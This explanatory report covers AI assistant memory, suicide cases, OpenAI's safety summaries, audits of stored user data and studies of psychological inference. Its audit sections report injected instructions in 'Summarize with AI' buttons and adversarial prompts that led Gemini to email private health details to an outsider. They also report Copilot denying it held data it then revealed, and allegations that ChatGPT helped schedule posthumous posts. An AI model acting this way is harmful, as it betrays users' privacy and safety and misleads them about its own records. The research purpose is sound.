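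Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had written for months to a ChatGPT therapist named Harry, and the log is nearly 1,800 pages long. Her parents, her closest friend and her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people, though the family has not sued.

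It isn't clear how much ChatGPT carried over from one of her chats to the next, and better memory might not have changed much. A record of her distress already existed, but nobody who could have gone to see her had read it. An assistant with perfect memory might still offer only a phone number. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a person trained in assessing suicide risk.

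### What the cases leave open

These cases show that a person can disclose a great deal to an assistant without getting effective help. We cannot tell from them whether memory caused a death or could have prevented one, because nobody can observe the same person using an assistant with a different memory system. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* makes this point about two earlier deaths.

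Such accounts do not establish causation, according to that 2026 paper, but they suggest that whole conversations can reveal risks that are not visible in single replies.

Memory also coincided with other factors. GPT-4o was unusually agreeable, and OpenAI had changed its rules on how ChatGPT should discuss self-harm. The Raine complaint quotes an August 2025 statement by OpenAI that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. This can happen within a single conversation, without any memory feature.

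In some cases the assistant may not have needed memory to recognize the risk. One of the 33 suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. Focal News reports allegations that he expressed suicidal thoughts in late March and that ChatGPT later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. The scheduling request would have been a warning sign on its own, though a note from March would have added to it.

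The number of people involved also makes single cases hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them will die whatever an assistant tells them, so a death that follows long conversations is not in itself evidence that the assistant contributed. Cases in which ChatGPT helped, for example by suggesting that someone call a friend, are just as hard to count because they don't lead to lawsuits.

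### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a much narrower kind of memory called safety summaries. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he is thinking of killing himself. On Wednesday he opens a new chat and asks for help finding a home for his dog. The second request is ordinary by itself, but with a short note about Monday's chat, ChatGPT can ask how he is before it discusses the dog.

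OpenAI uses a model trained for safety reasoning to write short-term safety notes when a conversation contains something that may matter later in a rare, high-risk situation. The notes currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and may then calm the conversation down, refuse to give dangerous details or point the person toward help. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create notes, how much earlier context to consider and how long to consider it. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, but doesn't give the number of days or the threshold for creating a note.

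OpenAI also keeps the notes separate from personalization, an approach with experimental support. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless long-term memories made models substantially less safe, because the models were more likely to read a risky request as legitimate. For example, a note that someone writes crime novels might make a question about violence look like research. A safety summary should make the assistant more cautious, but OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT weighs it against ordinary memories when the two conflict.

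Keeping notes under separate headings in the same prompt would probably not be enough. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) tested seven models on PersistBench and found that dividing memories into sections reduced leakage between unrelated parts of a user's life by only 8 percent on average. OpenAI's description implies that a note stays out of the prompt until it is needed, which is a stronger form of separation.

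### How to read OpenAI's results

OpenAI tested whether the model gave the intended safe response in conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. When the danger became clear only across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. Within single long conversations, the gains were 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and 16 percent for harm to others, but those tests did not require memory from an earlier chat.

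The announcement does not give starting rates or specify whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. The two interpretations give very different results, as with the suicide and self-harm figure.

| Safe responses before | After a relative gain of 39% | After a gain of 39 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 69% |
| 50% | 70% | 89% |
| 70% | 97% | Impossible |

The figures can still be used to calculate a minimum failure rate before the change, because no pass rate can exceed 100 percent. If the gain was relative, the earlier pass rate was at most 100/1.39, or 72 percent, so the model failed at least 28 percent of the suicide and self-harm tests. If the gain was in percentage points, it failed at least 39 percent.

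OpenAI built the cases behind those failure rates to be hard. In its October 2025 announcement, the company said that it selects such tests because they are likely to produce bad responses, and that the error rates do not represent normal use. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use the safety context more carefully, so the notes may account for only part of the gain.

OpenAI scored the notes separately, and in more than 4,000 evaluations they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The notes were therefore nearly always relevant but less reliably accurate. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contained a trivial error or, if the scale starts at 1, that one note in six got the lowest score and the rest were perfect. The difference matters because a note that a man "has a plan", when he said only that he sometimes wishes he were dead, could change how ChatGPT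 treats him for as long as the note lasts.

In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the safety notes. This is good evidence that the notes did not make ordinary replies noticeably worse, although rare false alarms would not show up in an average preference.

Experts also disagree about what a good response is. In OpenAI's tests from October 2025, clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. At 74 percent agreement, kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be .48 if each clinician approved half the replies and .19 if each approved four fifths. OpenAI does not report comparable figures for the safety summary tests, but its definition of a safe response presumably involves similar judgments.

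### Tests by outside researchers

Single-message tests can miss much of the problem. The Raine complaint cites OpenAI's report on GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests but 73.5 percent in longer dialogues. Outside researchers have since built many longer tests, though most still cover only one conversation.

Clinicians, suicide prevention experts and AI developers designed *VERA-MH* (2026) to evaluate how chatbots handle suicidal thoughts. For its validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), researchers simulated 90 conversations with users at four levels of risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) notes that most such research concerns adults, and adds scenarios for adolescents. This gap matters because Adam Raine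 was 16 and Mathias Habib was 15.

Counting referrals reveals little about whether a chatbot keeps recommending help after a user declines it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), an audit from September, tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations about suicidal thoughts. Every conversation included a referral to outside help, and 99.7 percent had one in the first reply. When the scripted user declined, some chatbots stopped recommending help almost immediately, while the most persistent continued through nearly ten refusals on average. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less.

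The audit did not measure whether persistence helps, and a person who hears the same advice ten times may close the app. But the audit is relevant to OpenAI's defense in the Raine case, because a chatbot could refer someone to help 100 times and drop the subject each time. A note kept across conversations that the person has already refused a crisis line might help the assistant try something else, such as asking who could stay with them tonight.

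The closest outside test of memory after a crisis is *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 people, who each donated at least six months of conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant that had memory. Halfway through, in all but the control runs, the researchers inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. Afterward, the user either never mentioned the crisis again or returned to it while recovering, stuck, ambivalent, or outwardly well but still distressed.

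Mental health professionals helped design the scoring, which covered the quality of the advice and its timing. After a crisis, the assistant's advice fitted the user's readiness less well than in matching parts of the control runs. It usually came too early, especially when recovery had stalled. Premature advice became less common when users brought the crisis up again, but the assistant was just as likely to lag behind users who were ready for more. The assistant rarely gave explicitly unproductive advice. More often, it left out things clinicians expected, such as following up and planning next steps.

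The 14,256 simulations are variations on the lives of only 22 people. The assistant was Gemma 4-31B-Instruct, a much smaller system than the leading commercial ones, and the study did not test OpenAI's safety summaries. It varied the crisis rather than the memory, so it cannot show whether an assistant without memory would have done worse.

The study also produced a result relevant to note-taking in general. To build the simulated users, Min and colleagues had a language model extract small facts from the donated chats. Two researchers checked a sample of 244 facts and judged 83.6 percent faithful to the conversation. The model, Llama 3.3-70B, is now fairly old, and the researchers often disagreed with each other, but extracting facts is supposed to be the easy part of building a user model.

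### From a danger note to a psychological model

OpenAI's results and the logic of the dog example make a reasonable case that remembering signs of danger can help an assistant respond more safely. They are not evidence for keeping a full psychological model, because such a model differs from short-term safety notes in nearly every way that affects risk.

| | Safety summary | Case formulation |
|---|---|---|
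| Content | What a person said or did that suggests danger | Why the person's problem persists |
| How to check it | Compare it with the conversation | See whether its predictions come true |
| How long it lasts | A limited time | As long as it seems useful |
| When the assistant uses it | When a serious safety concern arises | Potentially in any conversation |
| Effect on the reply | More caution | Depends on the person |

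ChatGPT has good reason to ask the man with the dog about his safety whether or not it understands why he is suicidal. A formulation might add that he believes he is a burden and withdraws when people criticize him. That could help a therapist who sees him every week, but clinicians often disagree about such beliefs. The formulation could also do harm if ChatGPT used it mainly to sound more understanding, which is close to what Adam Raine's parents allege.

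Safety summaries would do little for Ruth, because her forty questions about her heart contain no sign that she might hurt herself or anyone else. They would not help in November either, when the flutter has become dangerous, because OpenAI's system does not cover medical emergencies. A comparable note might record that she fainted on Tuesday, which would help the assistant notice a new symptom but not understand why she keeps asking about the old one.

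Companies that don't store health information protect users' privacy, but a later chat could start without a warning that the user had disclosed suicidal thoughts, unless the company keeps a separate record for emergencies. Anthropic's default for Claude would, on a plain reading, keep such a disclosure out of ordinary memory along with everything else about a user's health.

Keeping a safety summary only briefly limits how long a wrong or outdated note can affect someone, and prevents one crisis from influencing how the assistant treats a person for years. But the clinicians who worked with Min and colleagues expected an assistant to follow up after a crisis, which it cannot do once the note is deleted. If a company keeps the note for months so that the assistant can ask about recovery, it will also need to record whether the person is recovering, stuck or only seems well. The system is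 then tracking a psychological state, and it needs much better evidence than a test of whether ChatGPT recognizes danger.

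## Audits of what assistants have stored about people

To learn what assistants have stored about people, researchers have asked users to download their own data and donate it. The experiments on sycophancy could not show this because they used notes that researchers had written or planted, and the companies' announcements describe memory features but not what those features have recorded.

### Eighty users and 2,050 notes

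*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, most of them in the United States and western Europe. Each had at least 90 days of active use and at least 100 conversations.

ChatGPT saves a memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", and each call left an entry in the data that these users exported. Dash and colleagues used links in the export to trace each entry to the user's message that had triggered it. They collected 2,050 memories from 1,058 conversations. The memories belonged to 65 of the 80 participants.

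The researchers then searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory". They found one in 84 messages (4 percent), so ChatGPT created 96 percent of the memories without a detected request. The search may have missed some requests, because the paper lists only English phrases and 30 of the 65 participants wrote mainly in other languages.

GPT-4o labeled the content of each memory using definitions from European data protection law. It found personal data, such as a name or an occupation, in 28 percent of memories, and sensitive data, the kinds that the law protects most strictly, such as health, religion and political views, in 7 percent. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) mistakenly reports the 28 percent as sensitive data.

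Health information appeared in 61 percent of the sensitive memories, or about 4 percent of all memories, but 35 percent of participants had some stored. The 35 percent must be a share of the 65 people with memories, because the paper also reports personal data for 91 percent of participants and only 81 percent had any memories. So roughly 88 health memories belonged to about 23 people, an average of nearly four each.

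Dash and colleagues labeled psychological content using seven categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. At least one category applied to 52 percent of memories. In one example, the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Another user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family".

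Most of the psychological memories were less intimate than these. Desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73 percent of them, emotions in 14 percent and beliefs in 11 percent. The seven categories also include non-literal communication, such as a user comparing their hair to a basket of bananas. Emotions and beliefs together make up at most 13 percent of all 2,050 memories, which is a better estimate of how much belongs in a psychological user model than 52 percent.

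Two of the researchers also labeled samples by hand. On the psychological categories, they agreed with each other 96 percent of the time and with GPT-4o 93 percent of the time. On personal data, in a sample of 100 English memories, they agreed with each other 88 percent of the time and with GPT-4o 74 percent of the time. These figures do not correct for chance agreement, which is high when a category is usually absent. Based on GPT-4o's counts, answering "no" to every question would have matched its labels about 90 percent of the time on the psychological categories. On the two kinds of personal data, it would have matched them 72 and 93 percent of the time, an average of about 82 percent, which is higher than the researchers' 74 percent. The percentages for personal and sensitive data are therefore rough estimates.

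Dash and colleagues also report that 84 percent of the memories were grounded in what the user had said. This figure measures how many of a memory's words appeared in the user's history, including notes that ChatGPT had saved earlier. When they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47 percent. A longer history contains more matching words by chance, and matching words can hide a change of meaning. For example, every word of the note "has heart disease" appears in "no test has found heart disease".

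A second test gives a better idea of accuracy. GPT-4o classified 77 percent of the memories as things users had stated directly or in other words, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. The researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with about 94 percent of them. Some apparently unsupported memories came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have. In other cases, ChatGPT had gone slightly beyond the message. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That guess is harmless, but the same kind of inference could turn a question about coping with panic attacks into a note that the user has them. This method also cannot detect when a well-supported inference is wrong about the person.

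### Mostly mundane, or half psychological

Memories in a larger sample appear less sensitive. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 users in countries including India, Brazil and Pakistan. About 65 percent contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the person works.

This is consistent with the 52 percent, because a single note can count toward both figures. Garimella would class "User wants concise replies" as mundane, while Dash and colleagues would class it as expressing a desire. When the two audits counted the same thing, their results were fairly close, with names appearing in 15 percent of Garimella's memories and about 11 percent of the smaller set.

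The samples also differed. Dash and colleagues recruited only regular users, and participants with any stored memories averaged 32, compared with 16 in Garimella's sample. People who talk to ChatGPT more have more chances to mention something personal. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass, done in a few hours for less than ten dollars, and doesn't report agreement rates for the labels.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied health information in what appears to be the same donated data, so their audit is not an independent check on Garimella's. They searched in several languages for requests to save a memory, allowed for misspellings, and still found that ChatGPT had created 95 percent of memories unprompted, compared with 99.4 percent in Garimella's audit. The 96 percent in the smaller study is therefore probably not an artifact of its English search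 terms.

The study's figure of 41 percent for memory entries that disclose health information is much too high to take literally. Most of those entries contain only background such as age, gender or occupation. The figure also contradicts the study's own risk scale, on which 82 percent of all entries got the lowest score, defined as containing no personal health data. Symptoms and stigmatized conditions, such as mental illness and addiction, account for 3.7 percent of entries. That is close to the 4 percent in Dash and colleagues' data, so about one saved memory in 25 seems to concern a health problem.

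A low average doesn't help the people whose assistants have stored those memories. Garimella found one memory that listed six drugs, several of them psychiatric, most with their doses. Another recorded a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder. Two contained working credentials, including a database password that a student had pasted in while asking for homework help. More than a quarter of users had memories that identified somebody else, such as a child, a former partner or a coworker. If ChatGPT noted that Ruth's father had a heart attack when she was twelve, it would be storing health information about a man who may never have used it.

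Zaman and Hoque also describe how an assistant can record a temporary complaint as a lasting trait. In one of their examples, with identifying details changed, a user asked about a current illness and the assistant stored the note "User experiences a persistent dry cough".

The memories quoted in these audits record that someone is lonely, afraid of failing or taking a certain drug. None is a case formulation, because they don't include what keeps the problem going or what would show that the note is wrong. ChatGPT has already stored fragments of a psychological user model, which create a privacy risk but lack the hypothesis that might make them useful.

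### What users can no longer see

All three audits rely on saved memories, the older list of separate notes. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also used dreaming, the background process that synthesizes past chats, but the exported lists do not include its results. Users donated the data for Zaman and Hoque's study in February 2026, so that audit covered only part of what ChatGPT could draw on.

Researchers may not be able to repeat these audits. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026, OpenAI had made a summary the default view in place of the list, and exports no longer seemed to include memory entries. Users can switch back to the list. ChatGPT may also show the sources it used below a reply, such as a past chat or a connected email, though OpenAI warns that these may not include everything that shaped the reply.

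Another way to find out what an assistant has stored is to tell it things and then ask for them back. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this for *FORGETMENOT* in June and July, using free accounts on five assistants, including Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each, from diet to past surgery, and made the details unusual so that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. They mentioned the details in ordinary conversations without asking the assistant to remember them. Then they deleted the chats, left the stored memory in place, and looked for the details in three ways.

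| Assistant | Details visible in its memory settings | Details given when asked "What do you remember about me?" | Details given when asked about each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Gemini | None | 17% | 30% |
| Copilot | None | 18% | 35% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |

Claude's settings showed as many details as the researchers could get by asking, while ChatGPT's showed little more than half as many. Across all methods, the researchers found that ChatGPT had kept 91 percent of the health details, although an OpenAI help page says the company trains ChatGPT not to remember such details proactively. An assistant's denial that it has stored a detail is also unreliable, since Copilot said it did not have one user's birth date but supplied it in response to a more manipulative prompt.

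Pasted text could also cause assistants to store details. When the researchers pasted documents that happened to contain words like "remember" and asked for help with them, the share of details Copilot kept rose from 40 to 65 percent, and Claude's rose from 31 to 47 percent. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies trying to exploit this by hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons for assistants to remember the companies as trusted sources or recommend their products first.

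Deletion worked better in some assistants than in others. Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. In the accounts without pasted text, ChatGPT still gave the correct detail in 27 percent of its answers to direct questions, Copilot in 24 percent, Replika in 13 percent, Claude in less than 1 percent and Gemini in none. Two days may have been too short, since OpenAI says that deletions take time to propagate. But CJR reports that in July 2025 Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology also found that ChatGPT and similar systems sometimes brought back deleted memories.

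These results are somewhat out of date. Anthropic and Google have both changed their memory features since the audit. OpenAI was extending the rebuilt version of dreaming to free users during the audit, so the ChatGPT accounts may have had either version.

The audit planted facts and checked whether ChatGPT recalled them. It could show that ChatGPT remembered a diagnosis, but not whether ChatGPT had inferred that the person was insecure or afraid of being left. No published audit appears to have examined what dreaming infers about the psychology of real users.

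### Who else might read it

Zaman and Hoque list data leaks, compromised accounts and shared family devices as risks of storing health information. Someone using a shared device needs no technical skill to see that information. If Ruth's partner borrows her tablet to plan dinner and asks ChatGPT what it remembers, the answer could include forty nights of worry about her heart. A stranger with her password could ask the same question.

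Courts can obtain records too. In the Raine case, OpenAI gave the court full transcripts of a dead teenager's chats. In a custody dispute, the other parent's lawyer might ask for whatever ChatGPT has stored about Ruth's state of mind. A note that she is "prone to anxiety" could look like a professional finding, even though a language model wrote it from messages she sent late at night.

Remembered details can also surface unexpectedly. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) warns of awkward or insensitive results, because users can't be sure what ChatGPT knows. It also describes a case where such recall helped. A nurse had suggested four vaccinations, ChatGPT suggested a fifth based on lab results the user had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. A ban on carrying health information between conversations would have prevented ChatGPT's suggestion.

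The consequences are greater when an assistant can act for the user. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and used prompts meant to draw out stored information. Gemini sent 59 of the 83 details to an outside recipient at least once, including an operation after a miscarriage and drinking that caused blackouts. Because the prompts were adversarial, the test doesn't measure how often such leaks would happen in normal use. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered details to write web searches, which is another way they can leave the conversation.

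Advertising is a more routine use. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to choose ads for users who have both memory and personalized ads turned on. Users can turn this off, and the company did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. When it announced its ad test, OpenAI said that advertisers would have no access to chats or memories and that ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health and mental health.

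The rule about sensitive topics limits where an ad appears, not which memories help select it. An ad beside a recipe could comply with the rule and still reflect what ChatGPT remembers about someone's health, unless another rule prevents that. OpenAI also says it does not target ads using data synced from connected health accounts, but Ruth typed her symptoms into the chat herself. The financial incentive is considerable, as CJR reports that OpenAI's ad pilot passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks.

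Some user information already moves between companies. The Keyword reports that OpenAI's American privacy policy, as updated in April 2026, covers purchase data that the company receives from advertisers, and cookie and device identifiers that it shares with marketing partners. Cox (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* that advertisers can also target people by phone number and email address. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that researchers at IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, found that six of the nine chatbots they studied passed chat titles or links to outside trackers. A chat title contains much less information than a memory profile, but one such as "Heart flutter again tonight" still reveals quite a lot about the user.

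OpenAI is more cautious with institutional customers. In its version of ChatGPT for healthcare organizations, the newer memory system is off by default, and the company tells customers not to enter protected health information while using it. OpenAI gives this warning because its contract covering patient data excludes the feature, so the warning doesn't prove that the memory is insecure. Still, people with personal accounts enter the same kind of information into this system.

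### A profile or the chats behind it

Most of these harms could also come from ordinary chat logs. Garimella thinks memory deserves separate attention partly because it is short. A chat history is full of recipes, homework and half-finished questions, and would take a curious person days to read. The average participant in Dash and colleagues' study had 32 notes, which would take a few minutes.

Condensing a user's history also brings scattered details together. Garimella gives the example of a user who lives in Berlin, works as a senior data engineer at SAP and has a pregnant wife named Maria. Perhaps only one person fits all three descriptions, though many fit each one. GPT-5 rated 83 percent of the 577 users with at least three memories at medium risk of re-identification, and 2 percent at high risk. Using only the same short notes, and none of the users' conversations, it also classified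 46 of them as dependent on ChatGPT for mental health support.

A memory can outlast its source as well, since deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

The counterargument is that the company holds the chats anyway, and anyone who obtains the full history can easily get a language model to write the profile. Dash and colleagues had small, freely available models read the conversations and predict what ChatGPT would save. Two of the researchers judged roughly 80 percent of the predictions they rated to be very similar to the real memories. So if Ruth is worried about OpenAI, or about a thief who copies everything, deleting the profile while keeping the chats would do very little to protect her.

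It would protect her more from people and software with limited access. Her partner would not search two years of chats on a borrowed tablet, and an email tool that reads only the stored notes cannot leak what isn't in them. It would also spare her from conclusions she never stated, such as one night's fear recorded as a trait.

Users can limit what an assistant learns by asking less personal questions. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites messages this way, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting. In a test with 36 messages, the researchers judged that about nine in ten of the rewritten versions got answers as useful as the originals did. For Ruth, though, this would remove the main reason for giving the assistant a memory, because ChatGPT would have no record that the same frightened person kept asking.

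## Studies of mistaken psychological inferences and their effects

An audit can compare a stored note with what the user wrote, but checking whether the note is right about the user requires a separate measure, such as a questionnaire or a clinical interview. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared language models' judgments of personality, mood and psychiatric symptoms with such measures. None tested whether a model can work out what keeps a problem going, which is harder.

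### Personality

Most personality studies use the Big Five, a standard set of traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had three models estimate these traits from interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the estimates with the results of a ten-question personality test that 518 of the participants had completed. No trait estimate correlated with the test above .25, and kappa stayed below .10, so the models agreed with the test little more often than chance.

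Yet the estimates were very consistent, with intraclass correlations of .81 to 1.00 across three runs of one model. Someone who keeps getting the same answer about their personality could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy. However, the test has only two questions per trait, so its unreliability may explain some of the mismatch.

Models seem to do better when they can ask follow-up questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash talk with 33 people about subjects such as a recent mistake and how they had handled it. The resulting personality scores correlated with those from a 50-question test at .38 to .58, depending on the trait, so even the most closely matched scores shared only about a third of their variation.

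The study closest to an assistant's situation is *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026). The researchers collected 62,090 real chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a small language model to sort the users into three levels of each personality trait. The model beat chance for some combinations of trait and topic. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the model's best accuracy was 61 percent and that longer histories helped. If the three levels were equally common, guessing would be right a third of the time, so the chats contain information about personality. But even at its best, the model was wrong about 39 percent of the time. A current assistant might do better, because the researchers used a much older kind of model.

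The easiest traits to infer also differed between studies. Zhu and colleagues' models inferred conscientiousness most accurately, but it was one of the harder traits to infer from the ChatGPT histories.

### Depression and other symptoms

How well a model detects depression depends greatly on what the person was asked. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) twice interviewed 110 people at a university, once going through the official symptoms of depression one by one and once covering their life history, including work, relationships, sleep and health. GPT-4 Turbo's symptom counts correlated with the interviewers' at .90 when based on the symptom interviews, but at .57 when based on the life history interviews.

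The .90 is best understood as a measure of reliability, because the model scored the same answers as the interviewer. It doesn't show that the model could detect depression in someone talking about something else. When Li and colleagues compared the model's estimates with a separate depression questionnaire, the symptom interview no longer had an advantage. Its correlation was .53, and the life history's was .55.

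A correlation of .57 is high for psychology, but GPT-4 Turbo still made many errors about particular symptoms. Only 37 percent of the symptoms it inferred from the life histories were present according to the symptom interview, and it missed 60 percent of the symptoms that were present. Its overall accuracy was 79 percent, but the published figures imply that marking every symptom absent would have scored about 85 percent, because most people lacked most symptoms. A model can therefore rank people fairly well by overall distress and still wrongly record that a particular person feels worthless.

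A depression rating can depend more on which language model produces it than on the person being rated. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, applied 880 combinations of model, instructions and scoring method to 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30 percent of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5 percent. Lin measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random person who screened positive on a questionnaire gets a higher score than a random person who did not. On average, two combinations that each reached an AUC of .70 disagreed on whether to flag a participant in 40 percent of cases.

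For example, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people about equally well in typical set-ups, with AUCs of .81 and .80, but Mistral gave everyone higher scores. In a group of 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss only one. Lin found that questionnaire results from 40 local patients could largely correct this kind of error, raising average accuracy from 61 to 75 percent. After the correction, two models still disagreed on one person in five.

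Lin also found that reversing the letters of the multiple-choice answers, with no change in meaning, shifted the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. This is a problem for any record kept over years, because the company will replace the model and a user's depression score could then rise even though the user feels the same. Lin tested only fairly small models and did not let them reason before answering, so leading assistants may be more stable.

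Newer models can be about as good as junior clinicians at reading a psychiatric interview. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview rated 100 items for each of three simulated patients. They matched an expert panel 72 percent of the time, which put them at the 64th percentile of 108 early-career clinicians. The clinicians had seen and heard the patients, while the models had only transcripts. But three simulated patients are a very small sample, and a psychiatric interview, unlike an ordinary chat, includes direct questions about symptoms.

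The clinicians in that study tended to infer symptoms that were absent, whereas the models more often marked an item "not assessable". Omitting a symptom is usually the safer error for a system that writes lasting notes. However, the models' errors in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* came mostly from treating ordinary experiences as signs of illness.

One solution is to store an inference only when the model is confident. In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that their depression detector's AUC rose from .789 to .904 when they counted only its most confident judgments. But Lin found that a similar filter removed many of the people who most needed attention. When Lin kept only cases on which at least 80 percent of the recalibrated model set-ups agreed, 24 of 45 people who had screened positive remained, compared with 82 of 104 who had screened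 negative.

### Agreement with a questionnaire

Lin compared the models' predictions with scores on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that asks people how often they had each of eight symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. A score of 10 or more suggests that someone should have a fuller assessment. The score is not a diagnosis, since grief or a physical illness can also disturb sleep and appetite, and some people understate their symptoms. A model that agrees with the PHQ-8 has therefore predicted people's answers to the questionnaire, which may differ from a clinician's diagnosis.

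Clinical validity also requires that a careful assessment confirm the model's result, that the model distinguish depression from similar problems, and that acting on the result help the person. Lin's results raise doubts about whether the model can distinguish depression, because its scores tracked symptoms of post-traumatic stress about as closely as symptoms of depression. Participants' own reports of the two were so strongly correlated (.84) that the study could not determine whether the model can tell them apart. People who talked more were also flagged more often than their questionnaire scores predicted, so someone who writes to an assistant every night could be flagged too often.

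If a questionnaire is the standard, an assistant could just offer it to the user, who would know what was being measured and could decline. Inference from chats would be more useful for people who would never fill in a form, but those people haven't agreed to an assessment.

### Differences between groups

In Lin's sample, women reported slightly more depression than men, but the difference could have been due to chance. Yet 14 percent of the model set-ups found a statistically significant gender difference where the questionnaires had not, and 16 percent rated men as more depressed than women. The psychosis study found only small differences in accuracy between most demographic groups but larger ones between research sites, which may reflect differences in culture, language or interviewing style.

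Information about the user can also change how a model interprets other people's emotions. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, asked 15 models what people in short scenarios would feel, such as a man who unexpectedly learns he will get a promotion. Adding a profile of the user changed the accuracy of 11 models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 91 percent correctly with no profile, 80 percent with the profile of a privileged user and 77 percent with the profile of a disadvantaged one. Several models did worse when the user was Muslim, non-binary or over 65, but some did better for the same groups, so developers would have to test each model separately.

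Models may also assume distress. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that when users disclosed an LGBTQIA+ identity, models often brought up past rejection or emotional vulnerability that was not in the question. Stating that the user was straight had little such effect.

None of these studies appears to report error rates by dialect. This is a serious gap because an assistant usually has only the user's words and could mistake an unfamiliar idiom for a symptom.

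### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare, such as the explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent that, by OpenAI's estimate, 0.15 percent of weekly users show. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of these users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 percent of everyone else (its specificity). Both figures are assumptions, not measurements of OpenAI's system. Among 100,000 users, the results would be:

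| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| No such signs | 4,993 | 94,857 | 99,850 |

The share of alarms that are correct is

sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

which here is 120/5,113, or about 2.3 percent. For half of the alarms to be correct, specificity would have to be about 99.9 percent. A detector might come close to that by looking only for explicit statements, which are easier to recognize than hints. But it would then miss people who never state their intentions, and OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

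The same arithmetic explains why results from clinics don't apply to the general public. In the psychosis study, 78 percent of participants were at high risk, and Llama 3.3 70B had a sensitivity of 93 percent and a specificity of 58 percent, so most of its positive classifications were correct. If 1 percent of an assistant's users were at high risk, about 2 percent of its positive classifications would be correct.

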